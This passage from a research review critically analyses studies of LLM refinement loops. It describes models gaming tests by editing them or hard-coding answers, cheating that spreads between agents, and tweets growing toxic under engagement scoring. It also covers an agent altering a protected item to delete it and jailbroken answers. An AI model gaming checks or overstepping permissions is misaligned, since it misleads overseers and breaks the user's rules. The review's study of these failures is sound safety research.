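Shukla and colleagues found that a 10% increase in a program's complexity was associated with 14.3% more flaws. Round number still predicted flaws when complexity was in the same regression, with a coefficient of 0.28, so growth may not fully explain the flaws. That result deserves only moderate weight, because complexity is an imperfect measure of growth and is partly a product of the rounds. If ten rounds make a program longer and the extra length brings flaws, the rounds caused those flaws, but a regression that holds complexity fixed leaves out that part of the effect.

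Whether to adjust flaw counts for code length depends on their purpose. A firm about to run a program needs the total number of flaws, while someone testing whether a model introduces flaws at a higher rate after many rounds needs flaws per line, or better, flaws per line added in each round. *SWE-chat* reports 0.12 new flaws per 1,000 lines in commits (batches of saved changes) that people wrote alone, 0.15 in commits that people and agents wrote together, and 0.47 for agents. Longer code alone therefore doesn't explain the agents' higher rate, though people may well give agents different kinds of work. *SWE-chat* doesn't break these rates down by round.

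Newer models still produce bloated code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on building programs in stages. At each stage, the agent received new requirements and could build only on its own earlier code. The share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5% of runs, which longer programs alone would not explain. In 77% of runs, a growing part of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. Prompts that asked for cleaner code reduced these problems at the start, but the code then got worse at about the same rate. *SlopCodeBench* did not measure security, so its results only make it plausible that growth and complexity would still matter if the older experiments were repeated with newer models.

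Existing flaws could also lead to new ones. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes tests in which frontier agents got the same task twice, once next to secure code and once next to insecure code. The agents carried weaknesses from the existing code into what they wrote, and prompts could reduce this but not stop it. In a refinement loop, the existing code is the model's own last draft. A flaw from round 2 could therefore make another one in round 3 more likely, and the onset rate would then actually rise as the chain went on. The tests covered single tasks, so the strength of this effect over ten rounds is unknown.

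### One request or three

None of these chains was compared with fresh code. Shukla and colleagues did not ask GPT-4o to write the round 10 program from scratch, with all its added features, so they could count the flaws in that version. If it had just as many, the cause would be the number of features rather than the rewriting.

Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*. They turned each of 792 programming tasks into three conversations of three turns that end with the same goal. In one, the user asks for functions step by step. In another, the user changes the request, and in the third, the user asks the model to restructure its code. They used the same tests whether the model got the task in one request or in three. The tests run the program and attack it, which is more reliable than searching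 the code for suspicious patterns.

GPT-5 produced a correct and secure program in 51.4% of cases after a single request, compared with 34.9% when functions were added step by step, 40.0% when the user changed the request and 44.3% when the code was restructured. Most of the decline came from programs that no longer worked. Programs that worked but were insecure made up 10.9% of answers to a single request, and 11.9%, 14.1% and 10.5% of answers in the three kinds of conversation, in the same order. For GPT-4o, this share rose from 8.9% after a single request to between 9.9% and 12.5% in the conversations.

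One can also measure insecure programs as a share of working programs, since people don't ship programs that don't run. Among GPT-5's working programs, 17% were insecure after one request, 25% after stepwise additions, 26% after a changed request and 19% after restructuring. Part of this increase could come from a change in which tasks the model solved. Restructuring is the most like refinement, and it had the smallest effect on security by either measure. But these conversations had only three turns, so they offer little reassurance about a loop that runs for ten rounds.

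### The share of chains that get worse

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran longer chains and instead reported the share of chains that gained flaws. They wrote 24 short Python and Java programs for tasks such as database access and password handling, each with complete security protections and its own tests. GPT-4o rewrote each program for ten rounds under each of four instructions, giving 96 chains. Three of the instructions were to add features, make the program faster, and make it more secure, and the fourth was a vague request. According to the scanner Semgrep, 43.7% of the chains ended with more flaws than they began with.

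The share was highest for added features (52.8%) and lowest for security (28.6%), in line with the totals of Shukla and colleagues. This breakdown is only a rough guide, because with equal numbers of chains the four shares average 41.0% instead of 43.7%, and none of them corresponds to a whole number out of 24.

The larger problem is that the share of chains that worsened can't show a net rise in flaws without data on how many chains improved and by how much. If 40 of 100 chains gain one flaw each, 45 lose one and 15 stay the same, 40% of the chains have worsened, but there are five fewer flaws overall. A loop that added and removed flaws at random would worsen a large share of chains and improve an equally large share. Chen and colleagues also plot the number of flaws over the rounds for GPT-4o, and it rises, most steeply for added features. That plot is better evidence of a net rise than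 the 43.7% figure.

They then repeated the experiment with three other models but counted only critical and high-severity flaws, so the lower shares below don't show that these models are safer than GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.5 separately reviewed the code for reliability problems, such as unfinished functions.

| Model | Chains with more serious flaws | Average change in flaws | Chains with more reliability problems | Average change in reliability problems |
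|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 10.5% | +0.13 | 42.5% | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | −0.01 | 52.5% | +0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2% | −0.13 | 46.9% | −0.29 |

Only GPT-5-Nano had a net increase in serious flaws, of about one for every eight chains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended about where it began, and DeepSeek-V3 ended with fewer. Four of DeepSeek-V3's 96 chains got worse, so the other chains must have lost at least 16 flaws in total for the average to fall by 0.13. The same pattern is stronger in the reliability columns, where GPT-5-Nano's average number of problems fell even though more than 40% of its chains gained problems.

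With every model Chen and colleagues tested, some chains of rewrites became less secure. But the average change in serious flaws after ten rounds was close to zero, with a rise for some models and a fall for others. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that refinement degrades security in all the models tested. The programs started with full protections, which if anything should have made a rise in flaws more likely.

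### Flaws that a scanner misses

A scanner checks code against a list of known patterns, so it can't easily detect that something useful has been removed. In one chain, the model was asked to simplify a program that protects a database from SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary input field. The model deleted a function called validate_user_input, which provided a separate check on what users type. The scanners Semgrep and CodeQL reported nothing new, because the remaining code still passed the user's text to the database in a safe form. An attacker probably couldn't exploit the deletion while that protection stays in place, but a later round might remove it too.

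Chen and colleagues compare the shares for scanner findings in the table (4.2% to 10.5%) with those for reliability problems (42.5% to 52.5%) and infer that scanners miss a lot. Much of that gap exists because the two methods detect different things. A half-written function, for example, is a reliability problem but usually not a security hole. At least one of the reliability figures must also be wrong, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall share (52.5%) is lower than its shares in both Java (62.5%) and Python (58.1%), the only two languages tested.

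A fairer comparison uses both the scanner and the reviewer to count security problems. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-5-Nano, again with Claude Opus 4.5 as the reviewer, and call an increase in the reviewer's count latent degradation. Without any safeguard, 11.5% of chains got worse by the scanner's count and 12.5% by the reviewer's. These may be different chains, so the scanner can still have missed many problems, but the reviewer did not find several times as many chains that got worse. Some chains will also have been counted as worse only because the reviewer was inconsistent.

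The same experiment compared seven set-ups:

| Safeguard | Chains worse by scanner | Chains worse by reviewer | Lines added or deleted, all chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% | 54,263 |
| Self-Refine | 11.5% | 10.4% | 91,086 |
| Reject rewrites with new scanner findings | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Reject rewrites that fail tests | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
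| Reject rewrites that fail either | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

There was more hidden degradation with a scan after every round (20.8%) than with no safeguard at all, which Chen and colleagues present as a finding in its own right. They suggest that the model treats a passed scan as proof of safety and then attempts larger changes.

The evidence for this is thin. All the shares in the table fit 96 chains per set-up, so 20 chains got worse under one set-up and 12 under the other. If the two sets of chains were unrelated, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 12% of the time (p = 0.12). But both set-ups used the same programs and instructions, so a proper test would count the chains that got worse under only one of them. The p-value from that test could be anywhere from below 0.01 to about 0.2, depending on how many chains got worse under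 both.

Other rows of the table are also evidence against the explanation. The model changed slightly fewer lines with the scan than without any safeguard, so there is no sign that scanning led to larger changes. When the scan was added to a rule that rewrites must pass the tests, the share with hidden degradation fell from 22.9% to 12.5%. If scans encouraged the model to weaken its code, that share would probably have risen. The safest conclusion is that scanning stops the flaws a scanner can detect and that its effect on other flaws is unknown.

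### A safeguard that rejects rewrites

SCAFFOLD-CEGIS is the safeguard that Chen and colleagues built themselves. Before each rewrite, one agent lists the parts of the program that protect it, such as functions that check input or permissions. Another agent writes the new version. The loop accepts it only if it passes four checks:

1. The program's tests still succeed.
2. The scanner finds no new flaws.
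3. The number of changed lines stays within a limit.
4. The listed protections are still there.

If a version fails, the model gets a description of the problem and tries again. After too many failures, the loop keeps the old code. In the database example, the code would fail the fourth check because validate_user_input is missing.

By the reviewer's count, only 2 of 96 chains got worse. Chen and colleagues compare this 2.1% with the 20.8% for scanning alone, but the natural comparison is with the 12.5% without any safeguard. The difference from 12.5% is still unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.006 on the same simple test). The zero in the scanner column isn't similar evidence, because a loop that discards every version with new scanner findings can't end with more of them, whatever the model does.

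The loop completed 77% of the requested changes, whereas the unprotected model completed all of them. Retries succeeded 53% of the time with feedback on the rejected attempts and 23% without it. A rejected rewrite leaves the program unchanged and so can't make it worse, which means some of the protection may come from having fewer effective rounds. Measuring this effect would require comparing chains with the same number of accepted rewrites.

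## Experiments in which the loop chases a score

The SCAFFOLD-CEGIS loop discards rewrites that introduce new security flaws. Many loops have no such check and aim for a score that doesn't measure harm, such as predicted clicks or the share of tests a program passes. This risks in-context reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in ways its user would not want. "In-context" means that this happens during a task, without any change to the model's parameters.

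### How a score can favour harmful versions

If the lamp firm's loop keeps a rewrite only when predicted clicks go up, it will probably keep the false "all day" and reject a later rewrite that restores the true figure. Selecting by score can therefore raise the harm rate by rejecting corrections, even if the model doesn't write more false claims.

In the two-rate model, with an onset rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 20%, the harm rate settles at 4.8%. If the loop accepts 90% of the rewrites that introduce harm but only 25% of those that remove it, the onset rate falls to 0.9% and the recovery rate to 5%, and the harm rate settles at about 15%. Starting from harmless drafts, the harm rate after ten rounds is then 7.0%, instead of 4.3% at the original rates.

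Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, give a formal condition for in-context reward hacking. Let *u* be the user's instruction and τ(t) everything the model has done and observed up to round *t*. R_h rates how helpful this is and R_s how safe it is. Reward hacking has occurred by round *t* if

R_h(u, τ(t)) > R_h(u, τ(1)) and R_s(u, τ(t)) < R_s(u, τ(1)).

A chain meets this condition when the model is rated more helpful and less safe than in its first round. A chain that starts out harmful and stays equally harmful doesn't meet it, and neither does one that becomes less safe without becoming more helpful. Any drop in safety counts, so a chain can meet the condition without breaking a policy. Chains can also meet it through noise alone. If both ratings moved up or down at random and independently, about a quarter of chains would qualify at any given later round.

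### Tweets rewritten for engagement

Wan and colleagues looked for this pattern in tweets. They took the topics and prompts from Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024), who had reported that GPT-4's tweets became more toxic as it revised them for engagement. In each round, the model got its previous tweet and an instruction to make it more engaging. GPT-3.5 judged the engagement instead of a real audience. The four models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-405B) are all old.

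Perspective API, a Google service that rates how toxic a text is, scored every tweet from 0 to 1. For each chain, the researchers then calculated Kendall's coefficient, which measures how consistently one quantity rises with another. It compares every pair of rounds. If *C* is the number of pairs in which the later tweet is more toxic, *D* the number in which it is less toxic, and *n* the number of rounds, the coefficient is

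κ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Suppose a chain of five rounds has toxicity scores of 0.10, 0.14, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.18. The later tweet is more toxic in eight of the ten possible pairs and less toxic in two (round 3 against round 2, and round 5 against round 4), so κ is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. κ would be 1 if toxicity rose in every round and −1 if it fell in every round.

The main result is the share of chains with a κ above zero, which Wan and colleagues call the toxicity growth rate. Because this measure ignores how far κ is above zero, a loop with no effect on toxicity would still have a growth rate of about 50%. With ten rounds and no tied scores, the rate would average exactly 50%, since the 45 pairs of rounds can't split evenly between increases and decreases. With five rounds, 18% of random orderings have five pairs each way and a κ of exactly zero, which leaves about 41% above zero. The baseline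 for the figures below is therefore 40 to 50%, not zero.

| Model | No protection | Model checks its own tweets | Prompt puts safety first | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 58.8% | 42.1% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 74.5% | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.75% | 60.0% | 35.0% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 57.9% | 70.0% | 52.6% |

Without protection, three of the four models are well above the chance level. GPT-3.5 is barely above it, although its average κ is significantly positive (p = 0.004). This is possible because the average takes the size of each coefficient into account, and the chains that rose probably did so more steadily than the others fell.

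The samples seem to have been small, because the percentages and test statistics are consistent with 50 chains for GPT-4, 32 for Qwen2.5-72B and 20 for Llama-3.1-405B. If those counts are right, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 64 to 95% for Llama and 63 to 86% for GPT-4, so the table is poor evidence that Llama is the worse of the two.

It's also unclear how much of the trend comes from rewriting for engagement. Every loop in the table has this goal, so none shows what would happen if a model rewrote the same tweets for another goal, such as clarity. In a second experiment, four copies of a model each wrote a tweet, GPT-3.5 picked the most engaging one, and all four copies revised that tweet in the next round, for ten rounds. If selection for engagement drives toxicity, the trend should have been stronger than in the ordinary loop. But the growth rates were slightly lower, at 50.0%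 for GPT-3.5 and 68.9% for GPT-4. Wan and colleagues describe the GPT-4 figure as a sign that competition strongly reinforces harm, but the comparison with GPT-4's 76.0% in the ordinary loop doesn't support this.

### What a toxicity trend leaves out

A toxicity score is a poor measure of whether text violates a policy. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) gives the scorer's definition of a toxic comment as, roughly, one so rude or unreasonable that it might drive people out of a discussion. The false phrase "all day" in the lamp announcement would presumably score close to zero, and a sarcastic tweet about a football team could score high without breaking any rule.

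The trend also ignores the level of toxicity, so a chain that rises from 0.02 to 0.05 counts as much as one that rises from 0.2 to 0.8. *Generative Exaggeration* instead counts tweets that score above 0.6, a common cut-off in research on online toxicity. The share of tweets above that cut-off in each round would be much closer to a harm rate. Wan and colleagues also dropped chains whose toxicity never changed. There may have been few of these, but they are evidence that the loop has no effect, and leaving them out inflates the growth rate.

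In *Generative Exaggeration*, models imitating social media users produced toxic replies when their prompts included tweets by those users. This suggests that toxicity could rise over refinement rounds for a reason that has little to do with engagement. Each round puts the previous tweet into the prompt, so a slightly toxic draft could make the next one toxic too.

LCO, the protective method, raises a separate problem. It works as follows:

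1. Before the task, the model lists three to five safety constraints, which become part of its instructions.
2. It writes five candidate tweets, and Perspective API scores their toxicity.
3. The model combines some of the least toxic candidates into two new tweets and rewrites some of the most toxic ones into two more.
4. GPT-4o picks one of the nine candidates.

The same scorer therefore helps to select the tweets and then measures whether the method worked. A method like this could lower the measured toxicity by selecting tweets whose toxicity the scorer misses. The final choice also favours safety. Wan and colleagues write that GPT-4o balances safety against effectiveness, but the prompt they print for tweets contains only an instruction to choose the safest text.

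The shared scorer probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, though. When the researchers used only the list of constraints, without the scorer, the growth rate was 47.4% for GPT-3.5 and 41.7% for GPT-4, compared with 55.7% and 60.5% when they used only the scored selection. Telling the model what to avoid apparently lowered the growth rate more than filtering its tweets did. A plain instruction to put safety first also beat the full method on two of the four models, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-72B.

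### Unsafe actions with tools

The other half of *LCO* concerns agents that carry out tasks with simulated tools, such as a to-do list or a bank account. GPT-4 judged whether an agent had behaved unsafely at any point in a task. Without protection, the share of tasks with unsafe behaviour was 31.7% for GPT-3.5, 22.2% for GPT-4, 21.5% for Qwen2.5-72B and 33.1% for Llama-3.1-405B. These shares are a form of cumulative risk, which can't be compared with the toxicity growth rates and doesn't show whether unsafe actions became more common as a task went on.

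In one task, the user asked an agent to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title. The first deletion failed because other work depended on the item, and the second failed because the item was protected. The agent then tried to change the protected item's status in order to delete it. That attempt also failed, but it counts as unsafe. The agent could hardly have made this mistake in its first step, because it hadn't yet run into the protection. In tasks like this, a higher risk in later steps may simply reflect when the obstacles appear.

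Wan and colleagues tested the effect of obstacles directly by capping the number of tool errors in a task. GPT-3.5 behaved unsafely in 10% of tasks with no errors, 14% with up to one, 32% with up to two and 8% with up to three. They suggest that too many errors made the agent give up before it did anything unsafe. For GPT-4, the rates were 10%, 8%, 4% and 6%. Each percentage appears to come from only about 50 tasks, and apart from the 32% there is no sign that repeated setbacks push an agent towards unsafe actions.

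With LCO, unsafe behaviour fell to between 4.2% and 7.0% for the four models. The exact size of the effect is doubtful because the main results give 7.0% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while a later comparison of the method's components gives 2.1% and 0.7% for what seems to be the same set-up.

### A judge that shares the writer's history

A score can also diverge from the quality it is supposed to measure. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind the tweet prompts, showed this with essays in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. The study is mostly of historical interest because it used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it compared a loop's own judge with human graders round by round, which few studies have done.

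The experiment started with 23 essays that people had written for college applications. One model played both the writer and the judge. In each of five rounds, the judge rated the essay from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality and suggested improvements, and the writer revised it. The writer and the judge were each shown either one or three earlier rounds. Running all four combinations on every essay produced 92 chains of revisions per model. Three people graded each essay with the same criteria, and nobody graded two essays from the same chain.

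With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 grade the essays without any history, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. So the inflation depended on the judge having taken part in the loop, not merely on the judge being a model. In the human scores, only grammar and punctuation improved throughout, while the other qualities levelled off after one round or got worse towards the end.

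GPT-4's judge also gave scores that were too high, but by less, and the human scores were rising again by the later rounds. Pan and colleagues raise only the possibility that stronger models are less prone to the problem, and two models are too few to conclude that they are.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human scores when the writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, even if that number was one. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant. Sharing the same history seemed to matter more than its length, although a longer shared history did widen the gap. Each combination had only 23 chains, and a significant gap in one and a non-significant gap in another don't prove that the two differ. Still, a developer could easily act on this result by giving the judge a different history from the writer's,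 or none.

None of these essays was harmful, so the experiment shows only a loss of quality. A model that judged safety inside the loop in the same way might become too lenient over the rounds, but Pan and colleagues did not test that.

### Repeated attempts at faulty tests

Coding agents chase a score when they try to pass a set of tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing collections of programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the task description or each other. They instructed the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passed had almost certainly broken these instructions, for example by editing a test or by writing code that detects the test and returns the expected result. Breaking instructions in this way is closer to a policy violation than writing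 insecure code is.

The researchers tested eight models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. When repairing real software with contradictory tests, the models cheated on average in 33% of tasks with a single submission, and in 38% with up to ten submissions and feedback after each failure. The extra submissions also raised the honest pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that models are more inclined to cheat after honest attempts have failed. That may be true, but five points is a very small increase for up to nine more submissions. If every submission carried an independent 33% risk, models would cheat in 98% of tasks after ten submissions. Most of the risk evidently depends on the combination of model and task, as with the prompts that never produced a harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. However, the comparison may understate the effect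 of repetition, because the agents could run code before submitting, so one submission could already include several rounds of trial and error.

When the agents could flag a faulty task for a person and stop immediately, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, a much larger effect than the number of submissions seems to have had on average. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed far less. An experiment that forces every chain to run for ten rounds could easily create harm that a loop with a sensible stopping rule would avoid.

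In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, report results for every round. They took 184 programming problems with four visible tests each and swapped the expected answers of two of these tests, making both wrong. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed and tried again, up to eight times. Hidden tests, all correct, measured whether the program worked.

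| Round | Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct programs | GPT-5, correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.9% | 82.4% |
| 1 | 60.5% | 71.4% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 79.7% |
| 3 | 55.3% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| 5 | 52.6% | 74.5% |
| 6 | 52.4% | 79.1% |
| 7 | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 78.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 8.4 points in the first revision and another 9.3 over the next seven. GPT-5 lost more in the first revision, regained most of it in the second, and kept alternating between losses and gains. It tended to change a correct program to satisfy a wrong test, then change it back when the next round showed a correct test that the program now failed. GPT-5 would therefore appear to lose more than Claude in a study of one round, but less in a study of eight. It would also look worse after an odd number of rounds than after an even number.

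On the full set of 250 problems with correct tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept improving from round to round. This is fairly good evidence that the faulty score caused the decline, rather than revision itself. However, this was a decline in correctness, not a rise in harmful output. Most of the models usually reinterpreted the problem until the wrong test seemed to make sense, and outright tricks such as hard-coding an answer were relatively rare. This behavior looks more like misplaced trust in the tests than rule-breaking.

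A model's training affects how it responds to such feedback. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, made 229 revisions that changed a program to fit a wrong test. After extra training that rewarded passing tests, it made 855. When the researchers added misleading tests to the training data, the number fell to 85. On these problems, the model trained this way was more accurate after eight revisions than at the start (50.5% against 47.7%).

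### Cheating that spreads between agents

*COBALT* tracks programs by round but does not track rule violations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tracks rule violations by round in a current model, but its agents read each other's code. The tasks were *ImpossibleBench* problems with one wrong test, and every agent had an explicit instruction not to tailor its code to the tests. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

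Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents cheated only 2% of the time when they had no cheating neighbour, compared with 44% of the time when they had at least one. The increase therefore came largely from more agents seeing a cheat each round, with little sign that time alone made agents more likely to cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

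Some of the smaller experiments are more relevant to a loop with one model. In one, each agent saw a record of a cheat that the system had accepted, presented as the agent's own earlier attempt. Of 84 agents, 72 cheated again. In the two-rate model, that is a recovery rate of only about 14%, though the label "accepted" presumably discouraged the agents from correcting the cheat. When the same cheat was presented as a teammate's work, all 84 copied it.

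Rejecting a cheat didn't always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A loop that rejects a bad draft but leaves it in the prompt may have the same problem.

An accepted cheat in the prompt history also made agents more likely to cheat on new tasks. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

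Agents that were told how the score worked cheated more often, even before any rounds had taken place. Vaid told some agents, each working alone, that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among those with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that also had an empty record but worked in teams and were not told this. This difference was larger than the one seen after three rounds of spread through a network, although part of it could be due to working alone rather than in a team.

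Results for one model may not carry over to another. When the models could see a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated, while gpt-5.6-luna cheated almost every time.

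## Experiments in which the loop is told to remove harm

When a loop is instructed to remove harm rather than raise a score, harm usually falls, with most of the drop in the first round. The experiments showing this mostly used older or smaller models and prompts designed to produce harmful drafts.

### Four revisions in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without people labelling harmful answers. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful content. The loop worked as follows:

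1. The model answers the prompt.
2. It criticises its answer under one of 16 written principles, drawn at random.
3. It rewrites the answer to remove the harmful content.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat on the new version, up to four revisions in all.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The draft recommends an app, while the revision says that doing so would invade the neighbour's privacy and advises against it.

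Bai and colleagues used the revisions as training data and also scored them after each round. The scores came from preference models, which are trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The harmlessness score and a combined score for harmlessness and helpfulness both rose with every revision, while the score for helpfulness alone fell. That fall is partly intended, since refusing to help with hacking is less helpful to the person who asked.

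These are average scores, not harm rates, so they could rise just because harmless answers became more emphatically harmless. Bai and colleagues also warn that high scores are less reliable, and they suspect that their comparison data taught the combined preference model to reward evasive answers. When they read samples, they found few evasive revisions. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later improvements were harder to see.

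The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts. For large models, leaving out the critique made almost no difference. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) cites similar evidence that models can't identify the less toxic output while correcting themselves. The instruction to be harmless may therefore account for much of the reduction in harm, whether or not the model finds a specific fault. If so, repeating the instruction after the first round would add little.

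### Jailbroken answers sent back for repair

*Break the Breakout* (Kim, Yuk and Cho, 2024) reports the share of harmful answers after each round. It tested three open models of about 7 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b-chat, which had safety training, and Zephyr-7b-beta and Starling-LM-7b-alpha, which were much easier to jailbreak. Each model produced 2,623 answers from 619 jailbreak prompts. A separate "cost model", trained to score harm, rated each answer. If an answer was rated harmful, the original model was told to describe the problem and then write a new answer that opened with a refusal and offered a harmless alternative. This could happen up to ten times.

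| Round | Zephyr, harmful | Starling, harmful | Llama-2, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 74.1% | 11.9% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 0.6% | not run |
| 3 | 2.1% | 0.5% | not run |
| 4 | 1.9% | 0.5% | not run |
| 5 | 1.8% | 0.4% | not run |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.4% | not run |

The first round accounts for about 95% of Zephyr's total fall in harmful output and 98% of Starling's, although Kim and colleagues describe substantial gains up to the fourth round and a plateau after it. Zephyr's improvement between rounds 4 and 10 amounts to about 13 answers.

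The harm rate fell much more in the first round than it would have from trying again alone. If the loop had replaced each harmful Zephyr answer with a fresh answer to the same prompt, the expected harm rate would have been 64% if all prompts were equally risky, and higher otherwise.

Most of the remaining failures arose in the rewriting step, where the feedback was correct but the jailbreak was still in the prompt and the model followed it again. Kim and colleagues reduced these failures by formatting the original prompt and answer as JSON data, so that the model was less likely to treat them as instructions. Zephyr's harm rate then fell to 1.8% after one round and 0.1% after ten. The plateau in the table therefore depends partly on how the loop formats earlier text.

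### Why this curve can only fall

In this design, a chain stops as soon as the cost model classifies its answer as harmless. No later round can make that answer harmful, so the design fixes the onset rate at zero, and the measured harm rate can only fall or stay level.

If each chain stops at its first harmless draft, the harm rate would fall over the rounds even with a useless rewriter. Suppose 80% of first drafts are harmful, and half of all rewrites are harmful regardless of the draft. With the stopping rule, the harm rate falls to 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% over four rounds. If every chain continues instead, the rate falls to 50% in the first round and stays there.

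The stopping rule makes the recovery rate easy to calculate. About 93% of Zephyr's harmful answers became harmless in round 1, 45% of those still harmful did in round 2, 28% in round 3 and roughly 10% in round 4. The easily repaired answers left the loop first, so the falling rate doesn't show that the model got worse at rewriting.

The cost model also both stops the chains and counts the harm, so a harmful answer that it wrongly passes leaves the loop and counts as a success. It classified about 96% of answers correctly on a standard test set, which is good but not accurate enough to trust a final rate of 1.4%. If 2% of the answers it passed were harmful, Zephyr's true rate after ten rounds would be about 3.4%.

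Running every chain for all rounds would show how often the loop makes a harmless answer harmful. If this onset rate were 1%, the harm rate would level off at about 1.1% with the recovery rate from round 1, or about 9% with the recovery rate from round 4. The lower figure is probably closer, since newly harmful answers may be easier to fix than those still harmful after three rounds, but only the full chains could confirm this. A different judge should then count the harm.

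Safe answers can turn harmful in other settings. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested agents under continued adversarial pressure and measured the share of runs beginning with a refusal that ended in unsafe compliance. It was 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and at most 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. A loop that asks for less harm applies the opposite pressure, so its onset rate should be far lower, though a harmless answer in one round doesn't guarantee a harmless one in the next.

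### Chains that run on

In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran every chain for a fixed number of rounds. In the main text experiment, a version of Zephyr-7B completed prompts from a collection that tests for toxic language. Each round repeated an instruction to avoid harmful content and kept the whole conversation in the prompt. Average toxicity fell and levelled off within about six of the ten rounds.

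This result is better evidence than Kim and colleagues' falling curve that repeated safety instructions don't bring harm back, because here harm could have returned. But it is still an average toxicity score for a small, old model, and a level average could hide some texts getting worse while others improve. Large swings seem unlikely, though, because the model's possible outputs became less varied in meaning over the rounds. The score may level off largely because the model has stopped changing the text much.

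Liu, Mao and colleagues also inserted immoral instructions at rounds 2, 5 and 8, and measured whether the model's internal activity was more like its activity for toxic or non-toxic text. After each immoral instruction, the activity shifted sharply towards the toxic pattern, even if all earlier instructions had been moral. This measure doesn't show how toxic the written output became. But it suggests that several safe rounds give little protection if a later instruction pushes the output towards harm, as might happen in a loop that alternates between "remove harm" and "make it more engaging".

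A safety instruction can also fail within a single round. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Tan, 2025) tested one round of critique and rewriting on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 90 harmful requests. The researchers first suppressed the models' tendency to refuse by removing a direction from their internal activity. The two Llama-based models removed much of the harm, especially the one trained to reason before answering. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved little because they often failed to notice that the answer was harmful, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Llama-3.1 also often added warnings but left the harmful content in place.

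That last failure matters for the choice of judge, because a judge that responds to a cautious tone could record an improvement when the usable instructions haven't changed.

### Harm removed and useful answers lost

A loop can eliminate harmful answers by refusing every request, and a test made up only of harmful requests won't show that it also refuses harmless ones. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) trained an image-and-text model to reflect on its answers using a written policy. Against one jailbreak attack, the average share of safe answers rose from below 40% to over 90% after reflection. The comparison included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the model also refused more of those.

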